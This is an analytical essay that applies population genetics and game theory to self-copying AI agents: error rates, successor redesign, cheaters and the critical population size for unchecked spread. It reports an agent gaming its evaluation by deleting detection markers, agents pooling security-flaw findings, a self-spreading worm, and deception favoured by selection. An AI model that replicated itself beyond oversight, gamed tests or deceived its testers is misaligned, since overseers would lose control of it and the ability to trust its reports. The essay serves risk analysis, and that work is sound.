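Re⁻ᵁ < 1, or U > ln R.

With three copies per agent, the limit is 1.1 harmful errors per copy. Milder errors often lead to the same limit because each one does less damage, but selection removes it more slowly, so more agents carry it. Wilke notes that in many models the total loss of fitness is still 1 − e⁻ᵁ, where U is the average number of harmful errors per copy.

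Evolving robustness to copying errors may not save the population. O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010) found in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* that a higher mutation rate can favor robust viruses, but that this is unlikely to greatly raise the rate at which extinction is certain.

Agents have a better defense, because copying a file leaves the original intact. *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations* (Wylie and Shakhnovich, 2012) points out that the risk is especially severe for organisms that preserve no master copy. If a cell divides into two new cells, each intact with probability Q, it leaves 2Q intact successors on average, so its lineage shrinks when Q is below one half. An agent that keeps running and makes one copy leaves an average of 1 + Q, counting itself, so copying errors alone can't eliminate it, although a takedown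 can.

Small populations can die out at lower error rates. Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, define mutational meltdown as a decline in fitness, caused by accumulating harmful mutations, that ends in extinction. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* (2026) describes the feedback behind it. Drift lets harmful mutations spread to the whole population, which lowers its fitness. The population then shrinks, which makes drift stronger.

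For example, suppose that each copy receives 0.2 harmful errors on average and that each error lowers fitness by 5%. A formula John Haigh published in 1978 gives the expected number of error-free agents in a population of size N as N × exp(−0.2/0.05), or about 18 when N is 1,000. A group that small can easily die out by chance. Once it does, if no error ever reverses another, the best remaining agents carry one error each, and the process repeats. An agent that would otherwise leave two working copies leaves fewer than one on average after 14 such errors.

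### Model weights as the genome

The error rate can itself evolve if agents inherit their method of copying. Hintze tested this in populations of tiny language models, each with 10,761 weights. Each model wrote a short program that, when run, loaded the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as a child. The child inherited only the weights and wrote its own program, so a change in the weights could alter any part of that program, including the line that caused mutations.

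The program also contained a table of moves for a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Each population had 100 models. Each trial a model handled correctly, out of 80, multiplied its fitness by 1.2. A model whose program failed had a fitness of zero. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

The first column of the next table comes from Hintze, and the next two are calculated from the number of weights. The last column is based on the assumption that a quarter of changed copies fail, but Hintze reports only that most of the original model's mutants still worked.

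| Chance that a weight changes | Changed weights per copy | Copies with a change | Edge of a perfect copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.08 | 66% | 20% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 28% | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.8% |

The original model handled half the trials correctly. At every mutation rate, average accuracy among models that could still reproduce rose to between 57% and 60% and then stalled. Copying code took up 1,430 of the program's 2,030 bytes, so random changes to the weights damaged that code more often than they improved the moves. In another of Hintze's experiments, a lineage whose mutations were mostly confined to the table of moves reached a perfect score in 107 steps.

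The share of models that could reproduce fell over time, and faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out in what Hintze calls a mutational meltdown.

Twelve populations at that rate survived by switching mutation off. In nearly all their working models, two stray characters turned the rest of the mutation command into a comment, which the computer ignores. The models then copied their weights exactly, and for 20 generations no child differed from its parent. The change arose independently in all 12 populations.

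A perfect copier spreads because it has no broken offspring. Under the assumption in the table, its advantage at the highest mutation rate is 20%, as much as a model would gain by handling one more trial correctly. At the lowest rate, its advantage is below the drift threshold of about 1% for 100 models, so selection would have little effect on its spread.

Hintze then tried to prevent exact copying by giving a fitness of zero to every child identical to its parent. All 80 populations in this test died out, either through meltdown or because too few children differed from their parents. Hintze's results show that selection can disable a source of mutation without anyone intending it. But the models were very small and had one crude way of mutating, so the results don't show that every lineage of self-copying weights must stop changing or die out.

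### Networks that learn to copy themselves

In another experiment, the error rate fell sharply but not to zero. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved 1,000 neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network inherited a 100-bit string that encoded its design, then learned to copy such strings and to recognize handwritten digits. Its accuracy on digits determined its expected number of offspring, and its copying mistakes became the offspring's mutations.

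The networks made between two and seven mutations per copy in the first 15 generations and 0.04 in the last 500. By then, about 96% of copies were exact. Part of this drop came from changes to an inherited setting that divided training between the two tasks. Some later changes lowered the mutation rate by 2% to 13% while reducing the number of offspring by less than 0.1%. Lethal mutations also became less common, which Shvartzman and Ram interpret as survival of the flattest.

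One mutant illustrates the conflict between copying and digit recognition. A layer of its network switched from copying to digit recognition, which raised its accuracy from 93% to 96%. But its mutation rate rose from less than 0.02 to 5.5 per copy, and the share of its offspring that worked fell from 99.9% to 6.3%. Its fitness, the product of its accuracy and that share, dropped by about 94%.

The mutant still had one successful child, which carried six further mutations and had regained a low error rate. Three of those mutations later spread through the whole population. A high mutation rate can therefore produce a winning variant even though it harms nearly all its carriers, and the winning variant need not inherit the high rate.

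These networks had to use some of their training to learn accurate copying, while Hintze's models could copy a file exactly without extra training. This probably explains much of why only Hintze's populations reached a mutation rate of zero, but the experiments differed in many other ways. Shvartzman and Ram think the mutation rate in their experiment might have fallen further with more time.

### When copies are exact

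In living things, genetic drift and the time and energy accurate copying takes keep mutation rates above zero. These limits may not apply to agents that copy files, so selection can favor more accurate copying until every agent copies perfectly. Mutation can't then return through copying errors, because there are none.

Without mutation, selection would continue among the variants that already exist. In Harris's version of a theorem by Ronald Fisher for this case, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. In the earlier example of 90 residents with a fitness of 2 and ten variant agents with a fitness of 3, the mean is 2.1 and the variance is 0.09, so mean fitness rises by 0.043 in the first generation. When only one version remains, the variance is zero and adaptation stops.

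The programs in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) at first made only exact copies. They were then changed to produce two mutated copies each, and had to compete for limited storage. Among the faster replicators, a setting called the learning rate rose from 0.001 to around 0.015.

*Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* uses the term "mutational drought" for the lack of new useful mutations in small populations. A population of agents that copied themselves perfectly would have the same problem at any size. If defenders found a reliable way to remove one agent, there would be no copying errors to produce a resistant one.

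The argument for perfect fidelity assumes that most changes are harmful, which is usually true of random changes. If agents changed their copies deliberately and those changes helped often enough, selection could favor those agents while still favoring exact copying of everything else.

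## What changes when agents design their own successors?

The sweep times and survival odds above are mostly based on the assumption that mutation is rare and random. Under that assumption, a useful change arises in one agent by luck and spreads only as that agent's descendants multiply. An agent that edits its own code can instead aim for an improvement, and a thousand agents running the same language model may all make the same edit. The population can then adapt without any lineage taking over.

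### Selection, inherited learning and directed search

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao compare three ways in which a population can adjust to a changed environment. Their model is abstract, but two cloud providers make a fair example. In each generation, one provider closes all its accounts, and only agents at the other leave copies. Let p be the chance that provider A is the one that stays open, and f the fraction of a lineage's agents that use it. If each surviving agent leaves m copies, the lineage's average log growth per generation is

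ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is largest when f equals p. A lineage that put every agent at the safer provider would disappear the first time that provider closed.

Now let p change from 40% to 60%. Nearly all agents inherit the old 40% split, but one in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already uses the new one. That lineage's advantage in log growth is

Δ = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081,

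or about 8.4% per generation.

Under selection alone, each lineage keeps its split, so the population improves only as the adapted lineage displaces the rest. If that lineage starts at a share of q₀, the expected time for this grows like ln(1/q₀)/Δ as q₀ falls. Here, a starting share a thousand times smaller adds 85 generations. If no agent starts with the better split, the population never adapts.

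With inherited learning, in each generation the old lineage also closes a fraction λ of the gap between its own split and the best one, and its copies start from the improved split. Biologists call this Lamarckian evolution. If λ is 10%, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its original size in 22 generations. This time doesn't depend on the starting share q₀, so it stays bounded even when q₀ is zero.

Directed search adds a step before the learning. Each agent drafts several variants of its behavior, and an outside evaluator picks the best. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it in the next table. The table's figures are averages from Lo and Zhao's simulations, and "lost growth" is the growth a population loses by not using the best split.

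| Mechanism | Generations to remove 90% of lost growth | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Inherited learning | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Learning and search, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Learning and search, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Each additional variant helps less than the one before. Even an unlimited number would leave 50% of the gap after each search, or 45% after learning as well, so removing 99% of the lost growth would still take three generations.

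Learning also removes the adapted lineage's advantage as the old lineage improves. In this example, the adapted lineage's share typically rises only from 0.01% to about 0.015%. The better behavior becomes nearly universal while the lineage that had it first stays rare, much as when agents pass a skill between lineages.

Slow learning can even delay the last stage of adaptation. Agents that close less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation soon become fit enough that selection hardly removes them, but they take a long time to finish improving. If they close only 1% per generation (λ = 1%), the time is still bounded, but a population with no adapted agents needs about 230 generations to remove 99% of the lost growth.

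### Improving toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao assume that every change an agent makes moves toward the optimum, though by an uncertain distance. They also leave out mutation, which makes selection look worse than it would in a population that keeps producing new variants.

The first assumption matters more for self-copying agents, because the optimum in this model is the behavior that makes a lineage grow fastest. An agent that redesigns its successors to write better reports has a different aim, so its changes may raise the number of working copies, lower it or leave it unchanged.

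Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agents approach that target just as fast, and drafting more variants only gets them there sooner. Suppose the evaluator in the example favors a 50% split when the best is 60%. The learners soon reach 50%, where their disadvantage is about 0.020 per generation, a quarter of what it was. Selection has to remove the rest, and because it now acts on a much smaller difference, the adapted lineage would need roughly 570 generations to reach 90% of the population, compared with about 140 if the others had never learned.

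A real case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code. One of its agents earned a perfect score by removing the markers the evaluation used to detect made-up tool calls.

### A tree of designs

A redesign can also be much larger than a genetic mutation. Harris models successors as branches of an infinite tree, in which each program designs the next ones and no lineage returns to an earlier design. A good design is therefore permanently lost unless some agent keeps copying it, whereas in the genetic models a later mutation can restore it.

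Mean fitness therefore does not have to rise. If each program produces only one kind of successor, slightly worse than its parent, fitness falls forever, and selection can't stop the decline because there is no variation among successors.

A variant's own fitness can also be a poor guide to how well its lineage will do. For example, design A might have a fitness of 3 but all its descendants a fitness of 1.5, while design B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

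| Generation | Descendants of one A agent | Descendants of one B agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 8 |
| 10 | 115 | 1,024 |

A fitness test in the first generation would give A an s of 0.5, but from the second generation on, its lineage has an s of −0.25. Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent, which is the limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows, where Z(t) is the number of descendants after t generations. This limit equals the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness in each generation. The exponent is 1.5 for A and 2 for B.

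If two groups of designs never turn into each other, the group with the higher exponent takes over. A design can't have a lower exponent than any of its descendants, because their descendants are also its own. Exponents can fall along a branch, though, and a branch whose exponent falls below the founder's eventually loses its whole share of the population. But nobody can measure an exponent in advance, because it depends on programs that don't exist yet.

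Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable level under two conditions. The first is that reachable fitness has an upper limit, f*. The second, called η-locking, is that every program has at least a fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and makes only more locked copies.

To illustrate the proof, suppose f* is 2 and η is 10%, and take a level just below the maximum, such as 1.9. Some reachable program has a fitness above 1.9, so its locked copies multiply by more than 1.9 per generation. The rest of the population multiplies by at most 1.9. A program with a fitness of 1.9 or less leaves at most 1.9 successors. An unlocked program above that level leaves at most 2, but at least a tenth of them are locked copies that join the first group, so it adds at most 1.8 to the rest. The locked copies above 1.9 therefore take over. The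 same argument works for any level below 2, so mean fitness approaches 2.

Under the weaker condition that each program has a 10% chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, mean fitness can fluctuate forever. Harris proves only that its long-run geometric mean is at least η × f*, which is 0.2 in this example, and a population with that growth rate would die out.

An agent meets the locking condition only if it copies itself exactly and no longer redesigns its successors, like the models in Hintze's experiment that switched off their own mutation. Copying files exactly is not enough, because an exact copy of an agent that redesigns its successors will redesign its own successors too. By Harris's theorem, locked copies eventually take over, so the population ends up near its best reachable design and almost stops changing. Harris gives no estimate of how long this takes.

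It is reasonable to assume an upper limit on fitness for agents, because they can't leave more copies than there are machines. It is less reasonable to assume that each program's fitness is fixed, because defenders can change which designs do well. Harris also leaves out communication between agents and merging of their code, either of which could transfer a design between lineages and preserve one that would be lost in the tree model.

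### Do language models produce varied designs?

Both theories need new designs, and language models may supply fewer than one would expect. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite short programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid rewrite, so selection played no part. The programs steered an agent around a grid and were written in a small programming language made for the purpose.

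The main experiment combined 50 differently worded instructions with three starting programs, which gave 150 chains. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures in 300 rewrites. Most changes only swapped details, such as left for right, within a structure that had appeared before. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. Random mutation, which replaced part of the program with randomly generated code, produced about 143 structures per chain from the same starting programs.

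The number of structures per chain depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. It averaged 1.7 when models were asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when they were asked for "exploratory modifications", about as many as with random mutation. Models also differed. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a single structure in its least varied chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced 225 in its most varied one. That comparison is weak because each combination of model and instruction had only one chain. Gurkan and colleagues also didn't run the programs to see whether they behaved differently. Agents writing in ordinary programming languages might vary more.

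If the finding carries over to self-copying agents, the rate of useful mutation is not a single number. A change that a model tends to make would arise in many agents at once, and a change outside its habits might never arise. Suppose that residents introduce the same change into a fraction v of their copies. The ratio of variant agents to residents then follows

new odds = [(1 + s) × old odds + v] / (1 − v).

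The next table applies this to a large population, with an assumed v of 1%.

| How the variant spreads | Generations to 50% | Generations to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Selection only (5% edge, starting at one in a million) | 284 | 378 |
| Repeated redesign only (no edge, starting at zero) | 69 | 459 |
| Both (5% edge, starting at zero) | 34 | 109 |

When agents repeatedly redesign their successors, most of the slow early stage of a sweep disappears. Losing the variant by chance early on also matters little, because it keeps arising in new lineages.

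The same habit can spread a harmful change. If the change appears in a fraction v of copies, carriers leave a fraction c fewer copies, and no agent reverses it, the change's share of the population levels off at v/c. A change that appears in 1% of copies and reduces copying by 5% would settle at 20% of the population. At the same rate of appearance, a change that reduces copying by less than 1% would become universal. When many agents run the same model, a common variant is therefore not necessarily fit.

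### Breeding or natural selection?

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems are already evolving in a dangerous way. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between AI developers already amounts to Darwinian selection and will favor selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of people.

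Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that the result of selection depends on who controls reproduction. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want obedient and helpful systems, so selection resembles the domestication of animals. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

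*Evolvable AI*, by the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. But Müller and colleagues trust breeding less. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, summarizes their main objection. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't help an animal escape, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which does help a system escape. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control of AI reproduction to be centralized and complete.

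Boudry's 2026 response, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that developers have bred stronger chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. The example is less reassuring for agents, because skill at running commands, unlike skill at chess, helps a program obtain a server.

The essay, which also appeared in May as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), answers a further objection from Müller and colleagues, who note that anyone can copy and modify an open model and that some users will select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that these users are still breeders, even if their tastes differ. Medieval farmers had no central breeding program either, and their varied preferences produced varied breeds, not a single selfish type. This is a good answer as long as people start the copies. Once agents start some of them, whatever helps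 an agent copy itself tends to be favored everywhere, even though people's preferences vary.

Researchers also disagree about testing. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behavior and will miss rare, catastrophic failures. For instance, if one copy in 100,000 starts replicating unprompted, 1,000 test runs have a 99% chance of missing the problem, yet a million deployed copies would include about ten such copies. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that the AI's inner workings may remain hard to understand but notes that dog breeders also worked without knowing genetics.

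He adds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, since deception doesn't affect its future spread. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, which argues that companies retrain deceptive models and select against them. If they do, a model that deceives its testers successfully is more likely to be kept than one that gets caught. Harris works out a simple case in which genuine ability and deception each add to fitness and successors inherit them independently. A population that meets the two convergence conditions then ends up with as much of both as it can reach. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. Agents could still find ways to cheat on such tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling people.

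### When no human chooses which agents copy

The comparison with domestication fails when people no longer control reproduction, as Boudry accepts. People can lose that control gradually. Suppose people start one copy of each resident agent per generation, and the agent starts another itself. A variant with a stronger replication propensity starts 1.3 copies itself, but people dislike this and start only 0.5 copies of it. The resident's total is 2.0 and the variant's is 1.8, so s is −0.1 and breeding keeps the variant rare. If people stopped making copies altogether, s would be +0.3. It becomes positive once people cut the copies they make of both by more than 40%, well before they have lost all control.

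Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for this kind of transition directly. They would assess whether a system can start new instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, what produces those changes, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could clearly start new instances of itself and had access to other machines inside its test network, but it is unclear whether changes its agents made to their code persisted in their copies.

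Boudry thinks some AIs will plausibly go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases them, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He still disagrees with Müller and colleagues, mostly about how close this is. They cite the experiment by Air and colleagues as evidence of "unauthorized self-copying", but those agents were following the researchers' instructions.

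Boudry also expects selfish drives to take a long time to evolve. He writes of "thousands of generations of blind selection" in one essay and millions in the other. At the 54 minutes per copy that Air and colleagues measured, a thousand generations would take 38 days and a million would take about a century.

Both figures also assume blind variation. Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve much faster than living things because it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design. Lo and Zhao's model supports this expectation only if agents design their successors to leave more copies. Agents bred to be helpful would presumably design their successors to be helpful, at least at first, so a greater tendency to replicate would still have to arise as a side effect and spread by selection. Someone who wanted agents to spread could remove that delay by making replication their goal.

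## Can free-riding variants spread among cooperating agents?

Most of the selection coefficients used so far stay the same whether a variant is rare or common. This is unrealistic for cheaters, variants that use what cooperating agents provide but contribute less, because they gain most when cooperators are common.

Agents already share information that a free-rider could exploit. Crawley and Tanaka cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents set up a message board on the company's internal systems and shared what they had learned about security flaws. A variant that read such a board but never posted would benefit from the other agents' findings without having to search for flaws itself.

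### When the edge depends on the share

If s changes with the variant's share x, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = s(x) x(1 − x),

with time in generations and s small. (For larger edges, multiply the odds by 1 + s(x) each generation.) Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. The share stops changing at 0, at 1, and at any value x* where s(x*) = 0. If s is positive below x* and negative above it, the share returns to x* after a disturbance. If the signs are the other way round, the share moves away from x*, which then acts as a threshold.

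Suppose agents work in random pairs. Two cooperators leave 1.6 working copies each, and two cheaters leave 0.9 each. The next table varies how many copies each agent leaves in a mixed pair. All figures are assumptions.

| Copies left by a cooperator paired with a cheater | Copies left by that cheater | s when cheaters are rare | s when nearly all agents cheat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.8 | +12.5% | +29% | Cheaters take over |
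| 1.2 | 1.8 | +12.5% | −25% | Cheaters settle at 40% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | −12.5% | +29% | Cheaters take over only if they start above 50% |

In the stable mixture, the two types have equal fitness. If a share x of the population are cheaters, a cooperator leaves 1.6(1 − x) + 1.2x copies on average and a cheater leaves 1.8(1 − x) + 0.9x. These are equal when 0.2 = 0.5x, so x* = 0.4. Cheaters that start at 1% of the population reach about 34% after 50 generations, whereas with a constant fitness advantage of 12.5% they would have reached 78%.

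Game theorists call this case a snowdrift game. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* explains the name with two people whose car is stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other shoveled, but shoveling alone is better than staying stuck.

### Why a winning cheater can shrink the population

Cheaters take over when the interaction is a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, if x is the cheaters' share of the population, a cooperator leaves 1.6 − 0.9x copies on average and a cheater leaves 1.8 − 0.9x. Every ten-point rise in the cheaters' share lowers both averages by 0.09 copies, so cheaters stay 0.2 copies ahead. *Cooperative Virus-Virus Interactions* gives the general form, in which the cheaters' advantage equals the reproduction an agent gives up by cooperating, however common cheaters are.

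Meanwhile, mean fitness falls from 1.6 towards 0.9. It drops below one when cheaters pass 86% of the population, after which the population shrinks while the cheaters' share keeps growing. A variant spreads when its fitness is above the population's average, so selection can favor a variant that leaves everyone worse off.

Cheaters don't always reduce a group's total benefit. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found conditions in which yeast did best as a mixture of cheaters and cooperators (*A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*).

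### Cheating viruses, yeast and programs

In 1999 the biologists Paul Turner and Lin Chao measured the payoffs of cheating in φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. Viruses in the same cell share the proteins they make there, so a virus can gain by making fewer proteins and using more of the shared supply. *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* describes how the cheaters arose. Turner and Chao kept three lineages for 250 generations at five viruses per bacterium, so most viruses shared a cell. Three other lineages had one virus per 500 bacteria, so their viruses rarely shared a cell.

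They then mixed a virus from the crowded lineages with its ancestor at several starting shares. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that the evolved virus was 1.99 times as fit as the ancestor when rare and 1.28 times as fit when nearly universal. Its s fell from 0.99 to 0.28 as it spread but stayed above zero, so it should take over. But when the two types did not share cells, the evolved virus was only 0.83 times as fit as the ancestor. A takeover would therefore lower the population's fitness by about 17%.

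How far cheaters spread depends on which cooperators they compete with. In *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6*, Turner and Chao propagated the ancestral virus without letting different viruses share a cell, so that cooperation could evolve. The resulting viruses could coexist with the cheaters.

Cooperating and cheating yeast can also settle into a stable mixture. In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden grew two strains together on sucrose, which yeast has to split into simpler sugars to grow well. The cooperators made the enzyme that splits sucrose, and the cheaters did not. About 99% of the simpler sugars drifted away from the cell that made them, so cheaters could live on them. Cheaters spread when they were rare, but cooperators also spread when they were rare over a wide range of conditions.

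The 1% of sugar that a cooperator keeps explains this result. In the team's model, growth rises with roughly the 0.15 power of the available sugar, so a cell with 1% of the sugar still grows about half as fast as a cell with all of it (0.01^0.15 ≈ 0.5). Among cheaters, who have almost no sugar to share, that 1% gives a cooperator a large advantage. Among other cooperators sugar is plentiful, so the extra 1% adds very little growth, and the growth lost to making the enzyme matters more. The team could shift the balance by changing the size of that loss or by adding glucose.

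Cheaters also evolved in Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray started it with a program of 80 instructions. Mutants with 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbor's instead. These parasites multiplied faster because they had less to copy, but they could not reproduce without a host. When they became common, hosts became scarce and the parasites declined, which produced cycles. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to use the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

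Tierra let any program run its neighbors' code, which made parasitism easy. AI agents would need similar access to each other's resources. Some copies of Guan and colleagues' worm relied on another machine's model, but they were not parasites of this kind because they did so as a result of their hardware, not an inherited change.

### RNA parasites and the effect of droplets

Experiments with RNA show how parasites can destroy a population. *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system* (Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues, 2016) describes a host RNA of about 2,000 letters that carries instructions for the enzyme that copies it. Parasites of about 220 letters arose when copies of the host RNA lost those instructions. The enzyme copies the parasites too, and much faster because they are short.

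Every five hours, the team diluted the mixture fivefold with fresh ingredients. In an ordinary test tube, parasites became about 100 times as common as hosts, and then both declined until the team could detect neither. In water droplets about two thousandths of a millimeter across, both declined at first, recovered after about 45 hours, and then rose and fell in cycles.

Droplets help because some hosts end up in a droplet without a parasite. If droplets contain 0.25 parasites on average, a host has a 78% chance (e^−0.25) of avoiding parasites. At five parasites per droplet, the chance is under 1%. A parasite without a host can't multiply, because nothing in its droplet makes the enzyme. The droplets occasionally merge and divide, which spreads the surviving hosts.

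Separation is not enough if parasites can multiply without hosts. In *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016) supplied the copying enzyme to every droplet, so parasites could multiply without hosts. The useful RNA instead cut another RNA molecule, an ability the parasites had lost.

| Conditions | Fate of the useful RNA |
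|---|---|
| No droplets | Gone by round 4 |
| About a million droplets, all pooled after each round | Almost gone by round 7 |
| The same, but pooling only droplets in which the RNA did its task | Still common in round 9 |

Separating the RNA into droplets only delayed the loss of useful RNA. When the team also selected droplets by their activity, the useful share of the RNA rose from 19% to 92% within three rounds, even against a parasite that copied itself 1.46 times as fast. Selection was less effective when droplets were crowded. With an average of about seven RNA molecules per droplet at the start of a round, 28% of the resulting RNA was useful, compared with 83% when the average was 0.6.

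The payoff table shows why separation can favor cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating gains an agent 0.2 copies, while having a cooperating partner gains it 0.9. If a fraction r of agents work with their own type and the rest pair at random, cooperators do better when 0.9r > 0.2, meaning r is above 22%. This is an example of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. Agents that share discoveries only within one account could meet this condition if most accounts hold a single lineage, but a public message board would make it much harder to meet.

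Hosts can also evolve resistance. After 215 hours in droplets, Bansho and colleagues found a host that copied about as well as the parasites even when the parasites started out 100 times as common. Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues extended the experiment to 600 hours in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020). In competition with an early parasite, the original host less than doubled, while a host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold. New kinds of parasite had appeared by then, so hosts and parasites kept competing. All of this comes from a single long run. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) reported that five host and parasite lineages eventually coexisted in fairly stable proportions.

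That coexistence depended on how often the droplets mixed. In *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, members of the same group moved some of the evolved RNA into a reactor that stirred the droplets continuously. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) reports that the RNA lost its diversity and often died out. The researchers suggest that frequent mixing made hosts scarcer, which may have started a mutational meltdown.

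### A critical size for cooperating agents

The ecologist Warder Allee found in the 1930s that goldfish in groups survived a toxic solution longer than single goldfish. Ecologists now say a population has a strong Allee effect if it grows when it is above a critical size and shrinks when it is below it. Crawley and Tanaka's October 2026 model predicts this effect for AI agents that work together to gain access to computers. In their simpler model of agents working alone, population size doesn't affect whether the population grows.

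With collaboration, their equation is

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of active agents |
| t | Time |
| τ | Average duration of one joint attempt to add agents |
| p(N) | Chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds |
| κ | Average number of agents added per existing agent if the attempt succeeds |
| μ | Fraction of existing agents lost during one attempt |

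An added agent can be a new copy or an existing AI system that the population recruits. The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. If κ is no larger than μ, the population can't grow even if every attempt succeeds.

The model treats each attempt as a search through branching possibilities, which agents divide among themselves. Each extra step of depth resolves the same fraction of the remaining failures but multiplies the work required. If useful work is proportional to N, this gives

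p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^−β.

Here p_ref is the success rate at a tested population size N_ref, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^−β. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical size,

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β).

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts, p_crit is 20% and β is 0.035, so the critical size is about 463 agents. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, a population of 16 shrinks by about 10% per attempt, while one of 1,000 grows by about 2%. A safety test on 16 agents would miss this shift from shrinking to growing. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend increasing the number of agents gradually and measuring how their joint abilities change.

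The critical size is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Their five estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers unchanged, the critical size is about 1,780 agents at the lowest estimate and 88 at the highest. Each estimate rests on only three team sizes, and the test did not involve adding agents to a population. Losses also affect the critical size, which would rise from 463 to about 2,900 in the original example if takedowns raised μ by a quarter.

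The threshold also depends on how well large groups coordinate. If a bottleneck limits the useful work that agents can do together, there may be no size at which the population grows. If crowding reduces that work, there can also be a size above which the population stops growing. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

### Could cheaters push a population below the critical size?

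Crawley and Tanaka keep the mix of agents fixed as the population changes, so their model does not cover what happens when cheaters spread. The following extension is an inference from their equation, not one of their results.

Suppose that a share x of the agents cheats. Cheaters do none of the joint work but take more than their share of the new places, without changing the total number of places. Only N(1 − x) agents then contribute, so the population grows only if

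N(1 − x) > N_crit.

With a critical size of 463, a population of 600 cooperators would grow, but a population of 600 with more than 23% cheaters would shrink while the cheaters' share kept rising.

The decline would be slow at first. If half of the 600 agents cheated, the chance of success per attempt would fall from 20.7% to 18.8%. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the population would go from growing by 0.7% per attempt to shrinking by 1.2%. A population with many free machines might also grow too large to be at risk before cheaters became common. If cheaters survived longer because they avoided risky work, that could offset some of the harm. Cheaters therefore seem most likely to matter in a population that is close to its critical size, or that a takedown brings close to it.

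An experiment with yeast supports this narrower version. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) mixed yeast that make a sugar-releasing enzyme (cooperators) with cheaters that don't, in conditions where small populations died out because they released too little sugar. They diluted the cultures 667-fold each day and let them regrow. The mixed populations settled at about 9% cooperators but did not collapse, and they were only about 3% smaller than populations of cooperators alone.

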